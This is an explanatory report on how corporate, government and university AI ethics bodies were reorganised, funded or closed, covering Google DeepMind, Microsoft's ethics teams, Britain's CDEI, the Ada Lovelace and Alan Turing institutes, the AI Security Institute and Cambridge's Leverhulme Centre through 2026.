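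This arrangement separated many of Google's ethics researchers from the people building its most important models. In 2024 the company moved them into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* notes that the move came after Google paused Gemini's image generation, which had produced historically inaccurate images. The episode probably strengthened the case for closer contact, though the 2023 merger had already made the old arrangement awkward.

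Two years later Google decided to move many of its responsibility staff out of DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became chairman. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a message in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said that the Gemini models were in good hands and that he would keep advising DeepMind's leaders.

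Three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a loss of independence. One told Nolan that it was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google replied that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Later that month, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that about 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the date as early September.

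The team's work had changed a good deal since 2017 and now included testing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studying how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Its members told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also feared that they would know less about what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to test. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and that Google refused.

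Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary and so a weak source, says that safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay at DeepMind, and that the 90 would keep access to DeepMind's computers.

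| Date | Staff | New place in the company | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Most responsible AI staff | Marian Croak's centre in Google Research | Stability after Gebru's departure |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance office, global affairs | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | About 90 per cent of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, global affairs | Stronger work across the company |
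| 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closer to where staff build the models |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 people in AI responsibility | Global affairs | Responsibility teams closer together |

Each of these reasons is plausible, but the last two conflict. If ethics staff do better work near the people who build the models, moving them away makes their work worse, and Google did not address this in its public statement. The company could argue that people who test a model should not report to people in a hurry to release it. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates by August, so DeepMind was under pressure to release it. That concern would be a good argument for moving the testers to an independent office, but global affairs has its own interest in the results, because it represents Google to governments that may want to regulate the same risks.

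Safety staff who stayed in DeepMind did not necessarily have much influence either. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. A staff protest had been enough to make Google give up its drone contract in 2018. This time, more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months and resigned in June.

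Some of DeepMind's London staff have since tried to gain influence by unionising. They launched their campaign in May 2026, and Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionise at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union would at least keep its standing when a team's manager changed.

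### Microsoft's three bodies

Microsoft divided its ethics work among three bodies. The oldest, the Aether committee, was founded in 2016 and brings together researchers, engineers and lawyers from across the company to advise senior leaders on difficult questions about AI. Eric Horvitz, who also chaired the Partnership on AI's board, led it. GeekWire reported in 2018 that Horvitz said Microsoft had turned down significant sales on the committee's advice.

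Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, writes the company's rules for AI. It is part of the legal and corporate affairs department, and its head, Natasha Crampton, is a lawyer. The office reviews sensitive uses of AI and maintains the Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for product teams. When Microsoft published a new version of the standard in June 2022, it also announced that it would withdraw software intended to read people's emotions from their faces.

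The third body, Ethics and Society, worked directly with the people designing products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reports that the team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A former member told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them how.

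In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. Most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president responsible, told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get the latest models from its partner OpenAI to customers quickly. He presented the reorganisation as a way to put more of the work inside product teams. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

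Schiffer and Newton also describe one of the team's last projects, on Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the tool in several countries without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes instead.

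Microsoft has never explained why it closed the Ethics and Society team but kept the Office of Responsible AI. The reason may be their positions in the company. Ethics and Society belonged to the part of Microsoft that was trying to release OpenAI's models as fast as possible. Its advice took up designers' time, and the executive who could close it was also responsible for getting the models out quickly. The Office of Responsible AI reported to lawyers, who had no product to release.

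The office's work was also easier to justify. One written standard can cover every product, while a designer can attend only so many meetings. Customers and regulators ask companies for written rules and records of compliance, which the office could supply. Few outsiders would have noticed that a team of seven had persuaded a designer to drop a bad idea. This doesn't mean that rules do more good than advice. The closure may have made the rules less effective, if product staff found them as hard to apply as the former member said.

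### What ethics staff told researchers

Two interview studies suggest that these problems were common in the industry. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. The paper calls these people "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, the owner of a project coordinates it across departments without necessarily doing all the work. One of the three, danah boyd, was also a researcher at Microsoft.

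"Owning Ethics" (2019) found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs already strong in their companies. One was meritocracy, the belief that clever engineers can work out ethical questions for themselves. Another was technological solutionism, which favours problems that a tool or checklist can fix. The last was market fundamentalism, under which ethics is welcome as long as it does not cost too much. Ethics owners risked being ignored if they challenged these beliefs, but might produce checklists that changed little if they accepted them.

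For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers who were trying to bring ethics into product development. They found a gap between companies' stated policies and their practices, and identified three causes. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff, who had little formal power, relied on to persuade colleagues.

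The last finding applies directly to Google, which made at least five such moves between 2021 and 2026. Even a sensible reorganisation sets ethics staff back more than it does engineers, whose work remains necessary whoever is in charge. Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups. Gebru and Mitchell had complained to Dean about AI and about the treatment of women in the research division well before they lost their jobs.

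Both studies rely on what ethics staff said about their own work. Product managers might have blamed some of the same disputes on vague advice that came too late. People with frustrating jobs may also be more willing to talk to researchers. The studies are therefore better evidence of how companies obstruct ethics work than of how often they do. Their findings are somewhat more credible because the two studies reached similar conclusions four years apart, and because Andrew Smart, who co-wrote the later one, worked at Google.

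### Whether the work grew as it spread

Google and Microsoft have answered criticism of these changes by saying that more people than ever work on responsible AI, across many teams. Microsoft has the better evidence for this. In May 2023, two months after it closed Ethics and Society, it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full time. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gave a total of more than 400, over half of them full time. Full-time staff therefore rose from roughly 120 to more than 200 in about a year, several times the size of the team it had closed.

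Google's figures are harder to interpret. In April 2021 a spokesman told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in a year. The following month, Croak's plan to double her staff to 200 implied that she had about 100. Both numbers can be right if Google counted people outside her centre, but then the total depends heavily on whom it included. Google (2026) says that its AI launches now go through expert reviews. If this covers every launch, it is an improvement, because most teams could previously skip Gennai's reviewers.

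There is also a good case for spreading ethics work across product teams. People on a product team hear about a design while it is still easy to change, and a small central team cannot attend to every product in a company as large as Google. In her first project there, Mitchell tried to change how the whole company developed its products rather than build a separate department.

An ethics worker in a product team reports to a manager whose success depends on launching the product. Ali and colleagues found that launches usually took priority over ethics when the two conflicted, and hiring more people into the same position would not change that. A central team with its own senior manager can at least take a disagreement higher up, as Mitchell did over face recognition.

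The companies' claim is probably true of the number of people and reviews, but most of the visible growth has been in testing models, writing rules and checking that products follow them. This work is valuable, and some of it, such as testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons, hardly existed in 2017. There is much less sign of growth in published criticism of a company's own technology, the work that got Gebru into trouble. A company would need to publish how many launches its reviewers had delayed, changed or stopped, and how often executives had overruled them, to show that spreading the work had made it more effective.

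## Three British bodies with three kinds of funder

The British government has reorganised its AI ethics staff nearly as often as Google has. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) started in 2018 inside one government department, moved to another, lost its board and was later renamed. By early 2025 it no longer existed as a separate unit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, also founded in 2018 but funded by a private foundation, still has the same name, host and purpose.

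The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, opened in 2015, and ethics has only been part of its work. It is a useful comparison because it is legally an independent charity but depends heavily on public money.

| | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Ada Lovelace Institute | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | A government department | The Nuffield Foundation | A public research council |
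| Legal form | Advisory committee with civil service staff | Project of the foundation | Independent charity |
| Main source of pressure to change | Ministers | None visible | Ministers and the research council |
| Position in December 2026 | Divided among other teams | Same name, host and mission | Same name, narrower mission |

### The law that never came

The CDEI's first budget was £9 million, and ministers promised to make the centre a statutory body, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its job. Ministers usually need Parliament's agreement to close or redirect a statutory body, but not an ordinary committee. In April 2018 the UK government said an interim centre would start work straight away and the permanent, statutory one would follow "in due course". The government's consultation paper that June, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, called statutory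 status critical to the centre's capacity, independence and authority.

More than 100 organisations and individuals responded, and most supported the plan, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the reply from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Some businesses thought the plan paid too much attention to ethics and too little to innovation. Some charities and academics worried instead that the centre could not challenge bad practice while staying close to industry.

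Pending legislation, the centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. Under its terms of reference, it had to give independent and impartial advice but also consider how attractive Britain was to technology investors. DCMS added two safeguards after the consultation. The government would respond to the centre's main recommendations within six months, and the Secretary of State would lay its annual report before Parliament.

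Liam Byrne, the Labour opposition's spokesman on digital policy, complained that the centre had no statutory basis for its independence, according to UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. He also said that voluntary codes would not stop new algorithms from repeating old injustices.

The centre's two main early projects were a report on online targeting (the use of personal data to decide what people see on the internet) and a review of bias in algorithms. Its first chair, Roger Taylor, counted the reports among the centre's achievements when he left in June 2021, but he thought its less visible work with public and private organisations was just as important (*Reflections from Roger Taylor*, 2021).

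It is hard to tell how much influence the reports had. The UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* lists policies that ministers had announced in areas covered by the targeting report, including the draft Online Safety Bill. But the government had proposed a law on online harms before the report came out, so the list is better evidence of shared interests than of influence. The letter mentions a document from June 2021, so the letter came at least 16 months after the report. Unless ministers had replied formally before then, they missed their own six-month deadline by a long way.

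In September 2021 ministers dropped the promised law. They told Parliament that the centre's main role would now be "operationalising" the government's data and AI policy, and that its existing status was adequate for this (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department.

Ministers did not cite Brexit or the pandemic as reasons for the delay, though both had taken up much of Parliament's time since 2018 and may explain some of it. A centre that carries out government policy has less need of legal independence than one that examines it. The statement ruled out a statutory footing only "at this time", but the CDEI never got one.

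### The end of the board and the name

The same statement announced a new advisory board, which kept several of the old members. Two years later, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence was still its interim chair. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) published a list of the members, which the government withdrew with a note that the board had closed on 9 September 2023.

There was no other announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that the note did not trigger the usual email alert to subscribers. Viscount Camrose, a minister, told Parliament that the members had been on fixed terms that ended that month (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). So "sacks" is too strong, though ministers could have renewed the terms or appointed other people. One member had assumed the board would continue, until the department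 told members in about August that it would not. Lawrence said nobody had discussed it with him.

The department planned to replace the board with a pool of experts whom it would consult individually. This may have brought in a wider range of knowledge, but it also let officials decide whom to ask and when. The board, by contrast, had kept minutes, and its members had come through the standard public appointments process. The member who spoke to The Record thought the board's diversity had helped make the centre independent.

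A former senior official gave The Record a broader explanation for the decline. The official said people at the centre had at first assumed it would leave the department and become a separate body, but by the time it was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested" in its work. The official had an interest in blaming ministers, but the turnover is documented, and few of the politicians who took charge of the centre had any part in founding it.

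In February 2023 the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the centre from DCMS. On 6 February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) said the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately, since it developed tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Ian Murray, a later minister, said in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) that the renaming had not altered its remit. That is believable, because the important change had come in 2021. "Ethics" was an odd title by 2024, when the unit's main job was to help put government policy into practice.

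### Where the centre's work went

The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. According to another written answer, Murray's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), it had about 33 full-time staff in March 2024. In January 2025 DSIT divided the staff among three of its other teams. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) presented this as a way to put specialists closer to the people promoting AI. Google had given a similar reason for moving its own ethics staff into DeepMind the year before.

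In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to abolish DSIT as well. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the departments that would take over its main functions.

| Work | Team from January 2025 | Destination after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use of AI in public services, algorithmic transparency, and ways to analyse data while protecting privacy | Government Digital Service | DCMS, along with the rest of the service |
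| AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as they should) and the Manchester Prize for AI | AI Opportunities Unit | Unclear; AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | Probably DCMS, which took over digital inclusion |

Some of the centre's work has therefore returned to the department where it began. Penketh, of BCS, the professional body for computing, noted that DCMS was also returning to the name it used until 2023. She was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for a new government-backed group that aims to make AI auditing a recognised profession. The rules for responsible AI in public services may also become harder to coordinate, because the Government Digital Service is now in DCMS while the Cabinet Office leads efforts to get the civil service to use AI.

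It is unclear how much of the unit's old work continues. On 20 October 2025, Murray told Parliament that its work on public services had become part of the Government Digital Service (Murray 2025, *Innovation*). The next day, when asked how many people were now doing equivalent work, he gave no number and said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the service. The two statements could both be true if the staff had taken on different duties.

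The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the centre's clearest success. It is a form on which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The centre developed it with the government's Central Digital and Data Office, and they published the first version in 2021.

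At first almost nobody used the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A former member of the centre's board was surprised that the government's 2023 white paper on AI did not promote it. In February 2024, on the day it renamed the centre, the government said departments would have to use the standard. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that public bodies added 53 records over the following year or so. That brought the total to 59, up from six. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

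The standard therefore grew fastest while its original sponsor was disappearing, most likely because departments now had to comply, whereas before the centre could only persuade them. The larger Government Digital Service may also have had more influence over other departments than a unit of about 33 people.

The records are still incomplete. By the end of 2025 the government had published one for every tool that departments had identified by March that year, but this did not include tools used by the public bodies attached to those departments. Any tool that a department overlooks, or wrongly decides is exempt, will also be missing.

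### The Ada Lovelace Institute and its foundation

In its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017), the Nuffield Foundation welcomed the CDEI and said it had backed the proposal by the Royal Society and the British Academy that partly led to the centre. Four months later the foundation launched its own institute, with £5 million over five years.

According to the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*, the foundation also chose the first board and planned to appoint more members in 2019. The first four included the academic director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the head of the Turing's public policy programme. The chair, Alan Wilson, had previously run the Turing. The board was to lead on strategy and help secure the institute's long-term future. Legally, however, Ada is a project of the foundation,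 which could close it without asking anyone else.

This arrangement has protected Ada better than the government protected the CDEI. The Nuffield Foundation is funded mainly by an endowment, so it does not have to win elections or raise money from companies. It also chose to keep supporting Ada after the original five-year grant.

Other funders have added to this money. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation made a two-year grant of $500,000 to expand Ada's work on technology policy in Europe and elsewhere (*Nuffield Foundation*). That is about £200,000 a year, or a fifth of what Nuffield gave annually at the start. Ada is also a partner in BRAID, a programme on responsible AI funded by a public research council, so its work is not entirely separate from government funding. Nuffield is still Ada's main supporter, but Ada's strategy does not give each funder's current share.

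The Ada Lovelace Institute's founding partners included techUK, the trade association for the British technology industry, and Luminate, which also funded AI Now. Partners did not necessarily give money. In its *Strategy 2025-28*, the institute says it is independent of both government and industry and can therefore choose its own subjects and take a long view.

Most of the lessons in the strategy are about AI rather than running an institute. One is that a technology and the society using it shape each other, so a system has to be studied where people use it. Another is that there is often too little evidence to know whether AI systems work as intended, partly because few evaluations are public. Ada also concludes that governments, companies and others with power do not always take people's varied views of AI into account. It thinks new ways of consulting the public are promising, but only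 if politicians support them.

Ada also warns that ministers' focus on economic growth may lead them to make short-sighted decisions about technology, and that promises of widespread benefits often lack evidence. The CDEI could hardly have published such a warning after 2021, when ministers told it to concentrate on their current priorities and help make British technology more competitive.

Ada believes it has most effect when it spots problems early, brings together people with different interests, and explains technical questions clearly. It says it has influenced the governance of biometrics (technology that identifies people from their faces or other physical traits), the use of contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports during the pandemic, and the European Union's AI Act. Its strategy does not provide evidence for these claims, and many other groups were lobbying on the same subjects.

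Ada's plans for 2025 to 2028 have four parts: finding out what people want from AI, studying its use in public services, improving the incentives to manage its risks, and examining who has power over it. The last resembles AI Now's programme, and Ada also calls the market power of a few companies extreme. But it still presents itself as a convener and intends to work with industry as well as trade unions and consumer groups. The emphasis on power may have come from its funders, some of whom also support AI Now, but the other three aims are close to what Nuffield announced in 2018.

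### The Alan Turing Institute turns to defence

Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) founded the Turing in 2015. EPSRC is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The Turing's ethics researchers wrote guidance on AI ethics and safety that the government issued to public bodies in 2019, so for a time ministers relied on both the institute and the CDEI for some of the same advice.

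The Turing seemed secure in the spring of 2024, when the government had just committed up to £100 million to it over five years. EPSRC, the research council, welcomed a review panel's praise for the institute's "excellent work" and for the value of having a national institute in its *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024). But people inside the institute were unhappy about its management and a plan to cut the number of projects. In December 2024 more than 90 staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders.

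In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's board. The science minister, Lord Vallance, reports in *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) that Kyle proposed the institute focus on national security, defence and sovereign capability (Britain's ability to develop and run important technology itself). Defence was already one of the Turing's three main themes, along with health and the environment. Kyle also said the government might review the institute's longer-term funding the following year, which put the £100 million at risk.

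In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They criticised how the Turing's leaders had governed it and spent public money, and warned that it could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation the next month.

The recruitment website AcademicJobs reports in its *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* that the regulator issued formal advice in March 2026 and closed its case, but continued to monitor the institute's governance. It also reports that the chair, Doug Gurr, left on 1 April.

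Later that month UKRI published its own review of the Turing. The reviewers again found scientific excellence, but judged the institute's value for money and fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, and to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money.

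The Turing's lower marks may reflect a change in what the government wanted as much as a decline in the institute's work, since both reviews were positive about the science. The criticism of its governance is harder to dismiss as a pretext for the turn to defence, because staff had complained about the leadership before Kyle wrote his letter, and some of them were presumably worried about losing the projects he wanted to end.

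UKRI asked the institute to submit a plan by September 2026 for independent assessors to examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that academic reviewers had found "positive progress". The Turing had survived calls to close it, and its funding looked more secure than it had a year earlier.

The Turing's ethics research did less well. According to press reports in July 2025, the projects it planned to drop included one on social bias in AI. Those it planned to pause included studies of AI's effects on human rights and democracy, and of a global approach to AI ethics. The cuts also affected other fields, including work on health inequality and housing, and about a quarter of all the Turing's projects closed or moved elsewhere.

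The cuts began before Kyle's letter, under the Turing's own plan to do fewer things, so ministers were not the only cause. But the new mission makes it harder for the ethics work to return, and none of the recommendations UKRI published mentions ethics. The Turing could still study the many ethical questions that military AI raises, but a project on bias in housing or welfare decisions would be much harder to justify to a funder that puts defence first.

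The Turing's shift towards security is one of the clearest cases of mission drift among British research institutes, because the request for it is on the public record. Security was already part of the institute's work, however, so the change was not a complete departure. Unlike the CDEI, the Turing was a charity whose trustees could legally have refused the minister's proposals, but they would then have had to find other money for a large research staff.

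### From data ethics to AI security

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made ministers pay attention to the most advanced AI models. In 2023, while the CDEI was losing its board, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's office set up the Frontier AI Taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Its job was to study a different set of risks from the CDEI's, such as AI systems that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Taskforce had a budget of £100 million, compared with the CDEI's original £9 million.

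Hogarth had warned of "God-like AI" and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up. Lawrence considered this misleading, because even someone who thought such a system was possible would still have to decide what to regulate now. The CDEI's board had been looking at more ordinary systems that public bodies were already using. The Record gives predicting welfare fraud as an example.

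The two men were partly answering different questions, since Hogarth wanted to know how bad things could get and Lawrence wanted to know what a government could usefully do about it. A government can study both, and nothing suggests that Sunak closed the board to pay for the taskforce, since a part-time board of eight would have cost little. But ministers have limited time, and in September 2023 they were preparing for an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

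At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It is an alignment organisation rather than an ethics institute, because its main job is to test whether the most powerful models are dangerous. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias in algorithms had been the subject of one of the CDEI's first two projects. Ministers were expanding the institute, but within about a month of renaming it they also divided up the unit that had grown out of the CDEI.

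The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds, and published the results in *Science*. The CDEI's earlier report on online targeting studied a related problem. The new institute has more technical staff and can test the models themselves, but it treats persuasion mainly as a risk from advanced AI and does much less work on how councils and welfare offices use ordinary algorithms.

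The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Burnham moved it there in July 2026, when he broke up DSIT, though the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT in October. He also set up an AI Taskforce in his own office to lead AI strategy. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, as the taskforce's head.

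Other events also point to the AI Security Institute's standing. In September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the institute wrote directly to Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026), and his office published the letter the next day. By contrast, the CDEI's chair had answered to the Secretary of State at DCMS.

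Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget was to give the institute another £120 million, with £100 million more for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The institute's purpose remains unsettled despite more money and better access to the prime minister. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. It tests models before their release and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so it depends on cooperation from companies that a regulator might have to punish. Early critics of the CDEI similarly worried about its closeness to industry.

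Its legal position is also familiar. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would pass a law to make the institute an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. Two years later it was still an ordinary part of the government, and Burnham had moved it between departments without a vote in Parliament.

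## University institutes at Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford

Universities reorganise less often than governments or technology companies, and they give a new institute offices, a payroll and a respected name. In return, they decide whom it may hire and which donations it may accept. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) has lasted to the end of its founding grant. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 without having been able to spend a large part of its largest grant.

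### Cambridge's ten-year grant

CFI opened in October 2016 with £10 million in core funding from the Leverhulme Trust. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, by Huw Price, the centre's first academic director, describes ten projects on subjects ranging from aligning AI with human values to AI and democracy. Each project had an academic leader, most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and many involved CFI's partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

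Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* sets out the Leverhulme Trust's terms for the next group of centres. Each could receive up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, with a review partway through. At least three-quarters of the money had to pay for research staff. The Trust did not cover overheads, so the university had to pay for offices and other support. The Trust said it would not normally give a second grant, and that any centre that carried on would do so "on the initiative of the grant holder or institution". CFI was funded in an earlier round, so some details may have differed, but its grant was also for £1 million a year, for the maximum ten years.

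The founders knew from the start that the grant would run out, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who developed the proposal, wrote in 2015 that they would try to add longer-lasting funding. Counted from the centre's opening, the ten-year grant ends in about October 2026. Some of the money may last a little longer, because the centre did not expect to fill most of its research posts until April 2017.

### The same £10 million as an endowment

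The Trust could in principle have given Cambridge £10 million to invest rather than spend. If the university had paid out 4 per cent of the capital each year, the centre would have received £400,000 a year. If it had spent three-quarters of that on researchers, as the Trust later required, it could have employed four at £75,000 a year each.

| | £10 million grant over ten years | £10 million endowment at 4 per cent |
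|---|---|---|
| Yearly income, years 1 to 10 | £1 million | £400,000 |
| Researchers employed | 10 | 4 |
| Yearly income from year 11 | Nothing | £400,000 |
| Total paid out after 10 years | £10 million | £4 million |
| Total paid out after 25 years | £10 million | £10 million |
| Capital left | None | £10 million |

The endowment takes 25 years to pay out as much as the grant, but it still has all its capital at the end. To receive £1 million a year permanently, the centre would need £25 million.

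If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the grant's tenth payment would buy only what about £840,000 bought in the first year. An endowment that earned 6 per cent a year and paid out 4 per cent would grow by 2 per cent a year, so its payments would keep up with prices, but they would fall behind in a bad decade for investments.

For a new field, the grant was probably the better choice. Ten researchers can run several projects, train students and attract other funders, while four might struggle to be noticed. The disadvantage comes near the end of the grant, when good people start looking for safer jobs. In its ninth year, a centre that depends on a ten-year grant cannot offer anyone a three-year contract unless it has found other money.

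### Degrees, teaching posts and new money

CFI developed a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society well before its grant ran out. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes it as Britain's first master's in the ethics of AI. Its students have included lawyers, journalists, and staff of large technology companies and the National Health Service. They study mostly online and come to Cambridge for four separate weeks, according to UCAS's *AI Ethics and Society*. The group that started in September 2026 has its last week in Cambridge in September 2027, after the ten years of Leverhulme funding have ended.

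In 2023 the centre added a full-time course, the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. Students take modules and write three pieces of supervised research over nine months. They can then apply for the centre's PhD in AI and Society.

Courses bring in fees, although a university normally keeps a share of them. Courses may also protect a centre, because a university can let a research contract expire without inconveniencing many people, but it has to find somebody to teach the students it has admitted to a two-year degree.

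The teaching posts were insecure at first. In early 2023 CFI advertised for its first associate director for education, a half-time job for three years "in the first instance" (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence). In 2024 it sought an assistant professor to help teach the master's courses on an initial 12-month contract (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*).

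The situation had improved by October 2025, when CFI and two neighbouring centres announced six new assistant professors. Two of them joined CFI. Lucius Caviola studies how people think about AI and morality, and Dorian Peters, already an associate director there, works on designing technology that supports its users' well-being. These jobs may be permanent, but the title doesn't prove it, because the 12-month post was also an assistant professorship.

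Some of CFI's leadership arrangements are still temporary. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised a one-year job running the centre three days a week from January 2026. The duties included raising money and overseeing a "growing portfolio of teaching programmes". Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, became executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

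The centre also has to compete with companies for staff. In May 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, the associate director who led CFI's education programme, to work on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that he would continue teaching and research at Cambridge part-time. This leaves CFI with less of his time when it increasingly relies on teaching.

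No single donor seems to have replaced Leverhulme. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge fundraising appeal, invites both philanthropists and companies to become partners. CFI therefore now relies on a mixture of fees, university salaries and smaller grants instead of one predictable source of income. The mixture takes more work to maintain, but the centre could probably survive losing any one part of it.

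### What changed in November 2023

CFI began as a stand-alone centre, with support from Cambridge's existing humanities research centre. On 21 November 2023 the university brought it together with two other centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. One is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the CFI proposal. The other is the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds AI systems as well as studying them.

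This change was much less disruptive than the one that ended Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. All three centres kept their names, directors and subjects, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself a "useful umbrella structure". The institute's first director, Stephen Cave, came from CFI. He is now CFI's academic director and a co-director of the institute.

The main practical change was that a single team now handles the institute's budgets, recruitment, office space and grants. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager*, a job advertisement from July 2026, puts the institute's spending at about £6 million a year. CFI's Leverhulme money, at £1 million a year, would be about a sixth of that. Losing this money could still cause trouble for CFI, but the institute would have other income to keep shared services running.

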